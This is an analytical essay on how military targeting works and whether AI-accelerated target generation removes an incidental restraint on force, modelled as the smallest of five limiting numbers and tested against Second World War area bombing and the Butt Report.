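# What restrains the use of force when AI makes targets cheap to find

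## How a military target is found, checked and approved

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapons and in what order. Someone has to find something worth attacking, establish what it is and who uses it, locate it exactly, choose a weapon, estimate how many bystanders the weapon would hurt, and get a commander's approval. Skilled people used to do nearly all of this by hand, and one well-documented target could take days or weeks. Software, much of it built on AI, now does a large part of the searching and matching in minutes.

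Faster targeting could affect whether a government goes to war, since one that can strike quickly may be readier to start. It could also affect how much force commanders use once a war has begun, which they decide again and again, target by target. This second effect is the main subject here. Did the slow work of finding and documenting targets limit the amount of force without anyone intending it? If it did, what restrains force now that the work is fast?

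### What counts as a target

A target is a person, object or place that a force has identified, documented and put forward for attack. A house that a drone operator finds suspicious becomes a target only after these steps. Target generation is the process of turning raw intelligence into documented targets.

Official definitions of a target vary in breadth. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), limits the term to things that perform some function for the adversary. NATO's manual, *AJP-3.9*, includes any area, structure, object, person or group that a force might act against. The United States entered a formal reservation because it found this definition too broad.

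### One building, from first report to strike

Suppose an American-led force is fighting near a town, and an intercepted phone call suggests that an enemy headquarters has moved into a two-storey house on the outskirts. The steps below follow American procedure, which is unusually well documented in public, though some of them overlap in practice. Militaries call the sequence the targeting cycle because the results of each attack are used in choosing the next.

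Before anyone reports a possible target, the commander sets the objectives, the priorities, the standard for identifying targets and the limits on what subordinates may approve. A possible target, such as a house, should be dropped if striking it would serve none of the objectives.

Analysts in the command's intelligence directorate then look for more evidence, such as satellite images, drone video, further intercepts or an informant's account. They open an electronic folder for the house, give it an identification number and fill it in stages, from a basic description to the detail an attack requires. They also have to work out what the house does for the enemy. A headquarters matters because of the units it directs, so destroying the building achieves little if the staff can move next door the same day.

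The next step is to verify that the target matches its description in the folder and that the force may lawfully strike it. If the commander sees a high risk of error, or thinks civilians may share the building, he can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the folder, though their answers do not bind him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because doing so would overload the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. A board or similar body validates every candidate by comparing its folder with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may shoot). If the house passes, it joins the list of valid targets.

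A certified analyst measures the three-dimensional position of the aim point, the exact spot the weapon should hit. One target may have several aim points, say one for each wing of the house. Counts of targets, aim points, bombs and strikes therefore differ, and figures from different wars do not always count the same thing. A weaponeer then chooses the type and number of weapons and the fuse setting, using test data and computer models that predict the probability of damage.

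Another trained analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The method appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a later edition has replaced. The analyst marks out a zone around the aim point, or around the outline of the building, in which the weapon could do unacceptable harm. Its radius takes in the reach of the warhead and two kinds of error: the weapon may miss its coordinates, and the coordinates may be wrong. The two errors combine as

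$E_{total} = \sqrt{E_{delivery}^2 + E_{location}^2}$

where each term is the distance within which 90 percent of cases fall. With invented figures, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total of 10.

If the zone contains no home, school or other civilian object, the analyst records a low estimate and stops. Otherwise the analyst works through up to five levels. Each uses finer data and usually restricts the weapon more tightly, which shrinks the zone. At the first three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open must face less than a 10 percent risk of serious wounds. At the fourth, the bomb must explode inside the target or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments, and the predicted blast damage to neighbouring structures must stay below 1 percent. If a family home still lies inside the zone, the analyst goes to the fifth level and estimates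 casualties using population-density tables. Suppose the estimate for this house is four casualties.

The figure of four is less certain than it looks. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out passers-by and cars whose presence nobody can predict, as well as secondary explosions, such as from ammunition in the cellar. The images behind the figure could be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change, so a displaced family that moved in last week might well not be counted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff themselves warned commanders against treating the values as ground truth or exact science.

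A military lawyer advises on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law also applies at other steps in the targeting cycle. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) traces how militaries carry out the legal duty to take precautions through these steps, so a weak identification at the start is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

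The lawyer only advises on a strike. Its approval authority is the rank or office that must consent to it. On the American model, the joint force commander or his delegate approves ordinary targets, while certain sensitive targets go up to the secretary of defense or the president. Staff officers also rank the house against the other nominated targets and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list.

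According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the plans directorate then turns the database of targets into a war plan, and the operations directorate writes the orders for the units. The aircrew or missile unit plans the mission and attacks, after a last check that the house's location and use still match the folder. Analysts then assess whether the weapon hit, whether the headquarters has stopped working and what happened to the neighbours. They may recommend a second strike.

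### How long this took before AI

The most detailed timings come from the American-led campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five American officers who had seen the process firsthand. One recalled waiting weeks for the regional headquarters to approve the choice of weapons. Another counted at least seven bodies that vetted each target, and a third described different offices repeating the same intelligence review, weapon choice and harm estimate. Beckett also cites a general who said that every target took several days of coordination with American agencies and the Iraqi government.

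Five interviews are little evidence, and Beckett, an Air Force officer, was arguing for AI. One of the five interviewees did not think the process was slow. The most telling detail in his paper is that frustrated officers invented a procedure, "Planned Dynamic", that bypassed the official sequence and produced strikes in as little as three hours. So much of those weeks was spent waiting for an analyst to come free, for another office to repeat a check, and for an ally to agree. Software can greatly speed up the analysis without getting an ally to agree any sooner.

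According to Defense One, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the American command for the Middle East, has said that AI does hours or days of his planners' work in seconds. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a second-hand account of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says the time from detection to strike has fallen from hours to minutes.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

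The house went through deliberate targeting, in which a force plans an attack in advance on something it already knows about. Staffs often identify and locate such targets days or even weeks ahead, and they tend to use this process for large, sensitive or complex targets, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI.

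Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a rocket launcher that appears on a road and will be gone within an hour. The manual divides the response into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the checks on the house have a counterpart here. Operators must positively identify the launcher, compare it with the lists, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. They have far less time for each check, and a single armed drone can sometimes handle a target from detection to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both kinds of targeting but accept that the file on a dynamic target may be less detailed. They consider a file complete once it contains enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, and the amount needed varies by case.

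A force can also do the deliberate work years in advance and keep the results in a target bank, a stock of targets prepared before or during a war and held ready. American regional commands keep databases and folders for the wars they plan for, and Israel, according to Tollast and colleagues, uses AI to track and update thousands of banked targets. With a bank, a force can for a time attack targets much faster than its analysts find new ones. By some reports, the United States and Israel made nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours at the opening of the war on Iran in February 2026, which Tollast and colleagues explain by the decades of collected data they were drawing on. The information in a bank also goes out of date. For example, a clinic may move into a building that a headquarters has left, and the folder will be wrong until someone checks the building again.

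The number of targets a force needs differs just as much between kinds of war. A counter-terrorism force might carry out one planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic strikes a day. In a war between large armies, Tollast and colleagues expect hundreds of targets daily, and they quote a European general who would like to identify 3,000. Ministers and senior officials used to following single operations closely could not do so at that rate.

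### The no-strike list and the casualty threshold

Separate analysts from those who compile the target lists keep a no-strike list of places that should not be attacked. The American list covers hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas, along with a less sensitive class that includes homes, markets and power stations. The regional command maintains it and must compare it with the target lists whenever either changes. A school can lose its protection if soldiers store weapons there. The command may then reclassify the building, take it off the no-strike list and attack it, subject to the usual approvals. A restricted target is a valid target that carries conditions, such as a ban on using cluster munitions or a duty to consult another agency first.

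In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance manual, Germany pointed out that a site may be on the list for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed site does not always break the law. Allies may, for instance, want a building left intact for diplomatic reasons.

A casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. The American version, the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value", was part of the rules for a particular operation, and the secretary of defense or the president could set it. For the house, with its estimate of four deaths, a threshold of five would have let the commander on the spot approve the attack, while a threshold of zero would have sent the same case up the chain of command as a sensitive target.

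The Pentagon dropped the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous enough without one. The 2018 manual still refers sensitive targets to higher authority, but it rules out deciding a strike on casualty estimates alone.

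### Deliberate and incidental restraint

Deliberate restraint is force held back by a choice, a rule or a law. The cutoff value worked this way: Defense Daily describe commanders who wanted to go ahead with an airstrike and could not because the number stood in the way. They add that Lloyd Austin, the general who later became secretary of defense, was known to give such commanders some flexibility. People had made the limit, and people could loosen it at once, with no new equipment. (The word "deliberate" has a different sense here from its sense in "deliberate targeting", where it only means planned ahead.)

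Incidental restraint occurs when a military uses less force only because it lacks the capacity to use more. The campaign against the Islamic State had too few surveillance aircraft to cover Iraq and Syria at once. Iraq had priority because commanders needed the aircraft there, not because anyone meant to spare anything in Syria. The officers whom Beckett interviewed about Syria agreed that the shortage hampered operations there. More aircraft, or software that got more out of each one, would have removed the limit without any change in the rules.

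In practice, deliberate restraint and delay often occur together. At least seven bodies were deliberately given a role in vetting each target in that campaign, and they exercised restraint when they rejected one. But each review also took time, partly because analysts were scarce and offices repeated one another's work, and few of the officers involved thought the delay served any purpose. Faster software could shorten the delay without removing any body's power to reject a target.

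## The argument that slow targeting held violence down, and a model to test it

Israeli law professors Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa argue that armies' limited capacity has helped restrain their use of force, and that AI is removing that limit. Their article, *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of the US Naval War College's journal *International Law Studies*.

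Much of the criticism of AI targeting concerns mistakes, such as software that picks the wrong person or an officer who approves a strike without reading the file. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not depend on mistakes. It would apply even to software that proposed only lawful targets, in the hands of officers acting in good faith. It runs as follows:

1. The law of war permits more force than armies use.
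2. Moral, practical and technological constraints account for the gap.
3. Decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a person keeps the formal decision, remove the technological constraint.
4. Practice therefore moves towards the most that the law permits.

### What the law permits and what armies do

Armies may not deliberately attack civilians, or attack a military target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Within those limits they may attack enemy soldiers and military objects, but no rule requires them to. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), an earlier article on autonomous weapons, treats this freedom not to attack as part of the law's basic structure.

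A soldier remains a lawful target even while he is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette, unless he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. The two authors retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but he did not feel like shooting a man in that state and let him go.

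Shany and Shereshevsky describe the same legal limit in different terms. In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Shany calls the law a floor because it guarantees a minimum of protection, while Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, calls it a ceiling because it caps the force an army may use.

Armies stay within that line for several reasons. A soldier may pity the man in his sights or doubt that shooting him is right. A government may leave a lawful target alone to avoid widening the war, or spare the other side's political leaders in the hope that its own will be safe. These moral and practical constraints are deliberate. An army also cannot attack a target it has not found, but this technological constraint is incidental. Shany recalls that militaries used to run out of targets quite quickly.

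The moral constraint is the least reliable. As both authors concede, soldiers feel anger, fear and a desire for revenge as well as mercy, so human feeling may have increased the killing in some wars and reduced it in others. If the technological constraint disappears, it is far from certain that mercy will limit violence in its place.

### What the software changes

Shereshevsky illustrates the change by comparing a human staff that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day, which is about 180 times the rate. Shany gave Software Engineering Daily a lower figure, which he attributes to the Israeli military before the recent war in Gaza. He said a hundred targets used to take about a year and now take a week, or roughly 50 times the old rate. Both figures count targets produced, not targets attacked.

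The two lawyers think such software can also weaken the moral and practical constraints. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, suggests one way this could happen. Hesitation in war has given leaders time to weigh consequences and listen to dissent. Once a system presents its recommendations with high confidence, an officer who asks for more time can look incompetent, and one who disagrees can look reckless. She offers no evidence that this has happened in any particular headquarters, but it would be a second harm from speed, separate from the number of targets.

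The argument is in slight tension with Shany and Shereshevsky's earlier work. In 2025 they objected to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, because no one is left who could decide not to shoot. They did not extend that objection to decision-support systems. An officer can still refuse a recommendation, even if he rarely does, and they considered this formal freedom enough to distinguish the two technologies.

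Simple arithmetic removes most of the tension. Suppose an officer turns down one lawful target in five, out of mercy or caution. He attacks 8 targets when offered 10, and 400 when offered 500. He is as free and as merciful as before, but he orders fifty times as many attacks. The authors had warned in a footnote to the 2025 article that target-finding software could multiply targets and increase the suffering of war, but they did not pursue the point there.

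How far armies move towards the legal maximum depends on the constraints that remain. Shany and Shereshevsky expect the largest effect where deep hostility has already weakened moral and practical restraint. The maximum is also hard to determine because the rule against excessive harm leaves commanders broad discretion, and an army that reads the rule loosely will set the maximum higher.

Shereshevsky calls this part of his work theoretical analysis. He leaves open whether states in an intense urban war between bitter enemies would have destroyed much less without decision-support systems, or would have attacked just as widely, up to the limit of what human staffs could manage. For Gaza, Shany and Shereshevsky list several other possible causes of the very high number of civilian casualties, including vengeance, loose legal interpretations and the presence of fighters among civilians. If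 those causes would have been sufficient by themselves, the software mattered less than its output suggests. Shany and Shereshevsky propose remedies, including stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such systems, but how much a remedy could achieve depends partly on how much destruction the systems added.

### A parallel from privacy law

Privacy lawyers met a similar problem years earlier. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes protections that came from the difficulty of getting information rather than from legislation. American court files, for example, can contain social security numbers and financial details. The files were public, but reading them meant visiting a records office, asking a clerk for the physical files and searching through thousands of pages. That effort protected people about as well as a law would have, until courts put searchable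 documents on public websites.

Surden calls this kind of barrier a latent structural constraint, a difficulty that arises from the current state of technology and makes some activity impractical on a large scale. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out. Surden's distinction between latent and explicit constraints closely resembles the one between incidental and deliberate restraint.

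Surden also explains that policymakers overlook such constraints because they have little reason to ask what prevents unwanted conduct until it starts happening. The absence of a law therefore does not prove that anyone considered the matter and decided to leave people unprotected. Enough difficulty or expense stops nearly everyone in advance, whereas a law mostly deters people by threatening a later penalty. When the conduct becomes easy and cheap, the protection disappears, often abruptly. Surden asks policymakers to imagine that they had repealed a statute providing the same protection. Everyone would see that people had lost a right, yet a new technology can have the same effect without a vote.

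Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in the Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, all nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search but disagreed about why. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, while Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the monitoring. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. He thought legislation might be the best response, but Congress and most states had passed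 no law on the subject.

Bankston and Soltani, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, turned this reasoning into a test based on the cost of different tracking methods. The threshold is a tenfold difference in cost, according to the summary in Schneier's *The Changing Cost of Surveillance*. A similar test for targeting could measure the staff time spent per documented target. The increases in output that Shany and Shereshevsky cite would easily meet a tenfold standard, unless the staff had grown almost as fast as its output.

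High costs also affected which cases the police chose, because a force that could follow only a few cars for a month had to pick the suspects who mattered most. A headquarters that can complete only a few target files has the same reason to begin with the important ones, but it loses that reason when files take little work to produce.

Surden notes, however, that structural constraints block harmless and even desirable conduct along with the harmful kind. Slow targeting, for instance, could prevent a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. The parallel also has a limit that he had no reason to consider. An air force that cannot find particular targets may decide to bomb the whole district, whereas police who lack the resources to follow one car do not follow every car in the city instead.

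### The smallest of five numbers

Whether faster target generation leads to more strikes depends on what else is holding strikes down. A simple model makes this easier to work out. For any one day of a war, take five numbers:

- $W$, the strikes that commanders want to make
- $T$, the targets available to them
- $V$, the targets that the staff can verify
- $A$, the strikes that the approval authorities will approve
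- $D$, the strikes that the force can deliver with the weapons and aircraft it has

Each number is what that step would allow if no other step held it up. The force can then make

$\text{strikes per day} = \min(W, T, V, A, D)$

The smallest of the five numbers is the binding limit, the one that sets the number of strikes. Raising it adds strikes only until it reaches the next-smallest number, and raising any of the other four has no effect.

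In an invented example, commanders want 400 strikes a day and have weapons for 150. Their analysts find 10 targets a day, the staff could verify 40, and the approval authorities would approve 90, so the force makes 10 strikes. Software then raises the number of targets found to 500 a day, and the force later removes the other limits one at a time.

| Situation (invented figures) | Wanted | Targets | Verified | Approved | Weapons | Strikes per day | Binding limit |
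|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts find targets by hand | 400 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 10 | Targets |
| Software finds targets | 400 | 500 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 40 | Verification |
| Staff verify faster | 400 | 500 | 300 | 90 | 150 | 90 | Approval |
| Lower ranks may approve | 400 | 500 | 300 | 350 | 150 | 150 | Weapons |

The software multiplies targets by fifty but strikes by only four. The rest of the increase in strikes happens because people speed up verification and let lower ranks approve strikes, and they could refuse to do either. If new deliveries then supplied enough weapons for 450 strikes a day, verification would again limit strikes, to 300 a day.

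Suppose 20 officers verify targets and each target takes one officer four hours, so together they verify 40 in an eight-hour day. The force could reach 300 a day by assigning 150 officers to the work, or by keeping the same 20 and cutting each check to 32 minutes. The model gives the same number of strikes either way, but the hurried officers would probably miss more mistakes.

Of the constraints Shany and Shereshevsky describe, technology limits $T$, mercy and the fear of escalation limit $W$ and $A$, and the law works mostly through $V$ and $A$. Their conclusion holds only if $T$ was the smallest number in the model before the software arrived. If commanders want only 5 strikes a day, going from 10 targets to 500 adds no strikes unless seeing so many targets makes them want more. The limitless war in the article's title would require every other number to rise too, until the force could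 attack everything the law allows.

### Stocks, shortages and harm per strike

The model so far treats targets as a daily flow, but a force can also begin a war with a target bank. Suppose it has 1,000 banked targets that its staff verified and approved in peacetime, so that only weapons hold it back, at 150 strikes a day. Its analysts add 10 new targets a day. The bank shrinks by 140 a day and lasts

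$\frac{1000}{150 - 10} \approx 7 \text{ days}$

after which the force drops to 10 strikes a day. Over 30 days it makes 1,300 strikes. A force with software that finds 500 targets a day, and with enough verification and approval to keep up, makes 4,500.

Counting strikes during the first week would not distinguish these two forces. We can therefore infer little from the number of strikes in the opening hours of the war on Iran about how fast anyone was finding new targets that day, although software may have helped to build the target bank or keep it current. If the bank's files were outdated, the force would run out of targets sooner or hit more places that are no longer military.

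A shortage of targets can also change what counts as a target. Commanders who want 400 strikes a day but have targets for only 10 will press their staff for more. The staff can train more analysts, but that takes time. They can also accept less evidence for each target, go after lower-ranking fighters, treat a building as military because a fighter once slept there, or stop selecting individual targets and bomb an area.

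If they loosen the standard until they have 40 targets a day, the force makes 40 strikes, as many as it made in the example when software arrived and verification became the binding limit. But these strikes rest on worse evidence, and each may well kill more civilians. This matters for Shereshevsky's open question because, without AI, the force might have made 40 poorly documented strikes a day instead of 10 careful ones. In that case, faster target generation could make the bombing more discriminating, provided that the software's files are sound. Slow targeting is an incidental restraint, and it limits violence only while someone deliberately enforces a fixed standard for what counts as a target.

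The number of strikes is also not the same as the harm they do. For civilians,

$\text{total harm} = \text{strikes} \times \text{average harm per strike}$

In another example with invented figures, 10 strikes a day that each kill four civilians cause 40 daily deaths. If better intelligence and smaller weapons halve the deaths per strike but the number of strikes rises to 150 a day, the daily toll is 300. To keep it at 40, deaths per strike would have to fall by a factor of 15 from the original four, to about one death for every four strikes. So even if AI makes each strike more accurate, total deaths can still rise.

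Better identification does not always reduce the harm per strike, either. Shany described to Software Engineering Daily how the Israeli military in Gaza linked suspected fighters to their home addresses and attacked once they had gone inside. He said the military identified its targets more accurately but killed far more bystanders, because the suspects' families were in the houses. Shany also sees cases where better identification reduces harm, such as when a drone pursues one person instead of a large bomb being dropped on a crowded area.

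A defender of fast targeting could add that the total number of strikes also depends on how long the war lasts. A two-year war at 10 strikes a day would involve 7,300 strikes. If 150 strikes a day ended the same war in 30 days, it would involve 4,500. That reduction disappears if the extra strikes don't shorten the war, and they may well not, because staffs rank their targets and the additional ones tend to come from lower on the list.

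Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned about the deaths of soldiers as well as civilians. The man Orwell spared was an enemy soldier. If software helped an army kill fewer civilians but many times more soldiers, the war might look like progress by most measures of civilian harm, but they would still say it had lost an important restraint.

### What history should show

If the argument is right, there should be periods before AI when commanders wanted more strikes and had the aircraft and bombs for them, but held off because they had no targets. Idle aircraft and urgent requests for more targets would be much better evidence of this than a low strike count alone, which could have many causes. Strikes should also fall when a target bank runs out, and rise when target generation speeds up while the rules and the supply of weapons stay the same. The rise should be greatest where the two sides hate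 each other most.

The argument could be wrong in two ways. Commanders who ran short of targets may have loosened the standard for choosing them and kept bombing, in which case slow targeting made the violence cruder without reducing it. Or the supply of targets may seldom have limited the strikes, because political leaders, bad weather or a shortage of bombs stopped them first. If so, we would expect to find completed target files that nobody used. In either case, bitter wars fought without AI targeting software should be about as destructive as those fought with it.

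A mixed record would also fit the model. The same shortage could limit bombing in a campaign where political leaders insisted on identified military targets, and spread it more widely in one where they accepted attacks on whole areas.

Cases will be hardest to interpret when several numbers changed at once. If an army adopts new software and raises its casualty threshold in the same month, strikes will probably increase whichever change mattered more. Historians then need to know the order of events and the stage at which target files were waiting. A growing pile of unchecked targets would mean that verification had become the limit on the pace of strikes, while a long queue of approved targets would point to a shortage of weapons.

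## Bombing without identified targets: the Second World War and South Vietnam

The bombing campaigns of the Second World War are the strongest evidence against the idea that violence falls when targets are hard to find. Commanders had aircraft and bombs and wanted to use them, but for long periods they could not find or could not hit their chosen targets, so they bombed whole towns. Twenty years later, the American military did something similar with artillery and aircraft in South Vietnam.

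In both wars, planners and commanders had to decide whether to attack without an identified target, but the difficulty differed from case to case. British planners in 1941 knew which factories they wanted to destroy, but their crews could not find them in the dark. American bombers could reach Japan from June 1944, but their planners knew too little about its economy to be sure what to hit. In South Vietnam, commanders often did not know where the enemy was. Software that sorts intelligence would have helped the American planners more than the British, who needed better navigation.

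### Britain's oil plan and the Butt Report

On 15 January 1941 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's long-range bombing arm, to make seventeen German synthetic oil plants its main target. The planners assumed that half the bombers would find the right plant, and that on moonlit nights the average bomb would land within 300 yards of the aim point. They had little reason to believe either. Three months earlier Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, had estimated that between a fifth and a third of his aircraft found their main target, depending on the distance. On 24 December a reconnaissance aircraft had photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr industrial region. Crews had reported that 296 aircraft attacked the plants with more than 260 tons of bombs, but the photographs showed no major damage to either.

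In April the Air Staff raised its estimate of the average miss to about 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best conditions, which ruled out oil plants as targets. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, wrote in July that even the best economic target was "not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". The same month a new order directed the bombers to attack railway yards around the Ruhr on moonlit nights and towns on other nights. The planners chose yards close to industrial districts so that bombs that missed the tracks would still wear down the people who lived nearby.

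Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked a civil servant named Butt to find out whether crews were reaching even these larger targets. Butt examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July 1941. He located each aircraft from its photograph and counted it as having reached its target if it was within five miles. The Butt Report of August 1941 covers only crews who said they had attacked.

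| Crews who reported attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so crews inside it will often have bombed fields. About a third of the aircraft sent out never claimed to have attacked, and if we include them, roughly two in nine came within five miles of the target.

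Senior officers objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that Butt had looked at only a tenth of the flights. One suspected squadron commanders of giving the cameras to the crews they trusted least, although Sir Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought the best crews got them. Cherwell answered that the figures were striking even if they were inaccurate. Postwar research supported Butt, showing that 49 percent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

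### From railway yards to whole towns

The Air Ministry's planners now gave up calculating aiming errors. They took as their unit the German raid on Coventry of November 1940, which had amounted to about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants and had, by their estimate, cut activity in the city by 63 percent. In September 1941 they proposed to repeat it every month on 43 German towns with a combined population of 15 million:

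$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{800} = 18{,}750 \text{ tons a month}$

They expected only a quarter of the aircraft to reach the right town, so the force would have to take off with 75,000 tons of bombs a month. With three tons in each aircraft and 100 flights a month from each squadron of 16, they needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers.

The planners expected three bombers in four to miss an entire town, so, rather than stop bombing, they asked for four times as many bombers. Churchill told Portal that the existing force would be worth four times as much if every bomb hit. He doubted that bombing could win the war by itself, but he let the expansion go ahead.

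On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The main targets were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. Portal wrote the next day to clarify that the aim points were to be the built-up areas, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". *Area bombing*, a page on the history website WW2History, explains that cities were the only targets that average crews could reliably find night after night. It adds that before the war the British government would have considered such an order contrary to international law.

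Harris, whose name is still associated with the policy, took over Bomber Command eight days after the order. Peter Gray argues in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* that Britain moved to area bombing in small steps, starting before Harris took command. Gray is a retired air commodore defending the legitimacy of the campaign, but the dates support his account. The planners had moved from oil plants to railway yards near houses, and then to the houses themselves.

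Once the built-up area was the target, planners could choose a town because it was easy to find and burn. Lübeck, an old port on the Baltic, had little military importance, but crews could recognise the coast by moonlight, and the town's narrow streets were full of timbered houses. On the night of 28 March 1942 Harris sent 234 aircraft. They destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged nearly 2,000 more, over 90 percent of them homes, and killed 312 people.

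### Other reasons for bombing towns

Several of the men involved had wanted to bomb towns before anyone showed that crews could not hit factories. Portal had come to favour bombing towns in 1940, when he led Bomber Command. Churchill wanted to do at least as much to the Germans as they were doing to British cities, and he regretted that most oil plants were far from population centres. In December 1940 British bombers attacked the middle of Mannheim in retaliation for the raids on Coventry and Southampton. By June 1941 the chiefs of staff considered civilian morale Germany's most vulnerable point.

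Yet the belief that German morale was fragile had existed for some time without determining bombing policy. Ministries received many reports that German civilians were exhausted and close to revolt. The Air Staff took only a limited interest in these reports while it thought it could destroy oil plants, and began to take them seriously when that hope faded. The reports gave it a reason to bomb towns, which were the smallest targets its aircraft could hit.

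Factories would have been much easier to find in daylight. The RAF had tried daylight bombing in 1939 and 1940 but lost too many aircraft. British fighters could not escort bombers as far as Germany, and Portal was convinced that a long-range fighter could never match a short-range one. (The American Mustang proved him wrong in early 1944.) Commanders therefore chose to protect their crews by sending them at night, when they could not see their targets, and German civilians suffered much of the resulting harm.

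Having a bomber force was also a reason to use it. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly, and it had planned its war production around heavy aircraft. Portal reminded Churchill in October 1941 that they were already deeply committed. The navy wanted long-range aircraft for the Battle of the Atlantic, and if Bomber Command had sat idle for lack of suitable targets, it would soon have lost its squadrons to others who could use them. Harris badly needed a visible success, and he achieved one with the raid on Lübeck.

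Cherwell's case for bombing towns, made in March 1942, combined several of these motives. He calculated that each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless, and that the bombers Britain expected to build by mid-1943 could do this to about a third of the German population. Even this estimate depended on half the bombs landing somewhere in a town. Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, thought that the calculation contained serious fallacies and that the policy was too risky unless it was very likely to succeed.

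On this evidence, the failure to find factories best explains the timing of the change. It is less clear that accurate crews would have spared the towns, since the wish to attack them already existed. Accuracy improved later in the war, which allows a partial test.

### What the American survey found in Germany

Much of what we know about the results of the bombing comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the American secretary of war set up in November 1944 at President Roosevelt's direction. It had positions for 1,150 people, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. The teams often worked close behind the advancing armies, and four of their members were killed. They inspected several hundred factories, cities and other sites, questioned thousands of Germans, and searched for wartime records. They could not enter areas that Soviet forces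 held. A second summary, on Japan, followed in 1946.

A war department with an interest in air power had created the Survey, which concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. That makes its less flattering findings more believable. American air forces had entered the war confident that they could pick out single factories in daylight, and called the accuracy they reached in training "pickle barrel" bombing. In Europe, they counted a bomb as on target if it fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. Only about 20 percent of the bombs they aimed at precision targets over the whole war fell within that distance, though the figure reached 70 percent in February 1945. Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire caused some of the misses. Bombers also flew in formation to defend themselves, so their bombs fell in a broad pattern, and those that missed the factory landed on nearby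 buildings or in fields.

Britain had turned to bombing towns largely because it could not hit factories, so the figures for 1944 offer a partial test of whether better accuracy would end the practice. In the second half of that year, better navigation let the RAF return to industrial targets with part of its force, and the Strategic Bombing Survey judged those attacks notably successful. But the tonnage dropped on cities also rose steeply from the autumn. The RAF dropped 676,000 tons in 1944, nearly fifteen times as much as in 1941, which was enough for both kinds of target.

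The earlier city raids had done little to reduce German production. Most factories stood on the edges of towns and suffered relatively little damage, and output usually recovered within a few weeks. Attacks on oil worked far better. They cut the synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Bomber Command had given up on attacking such plants three years before, and the bombers still had to keep returning to them. At Leuna, the largest plant, it took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold average production at 9 percent of capacity.

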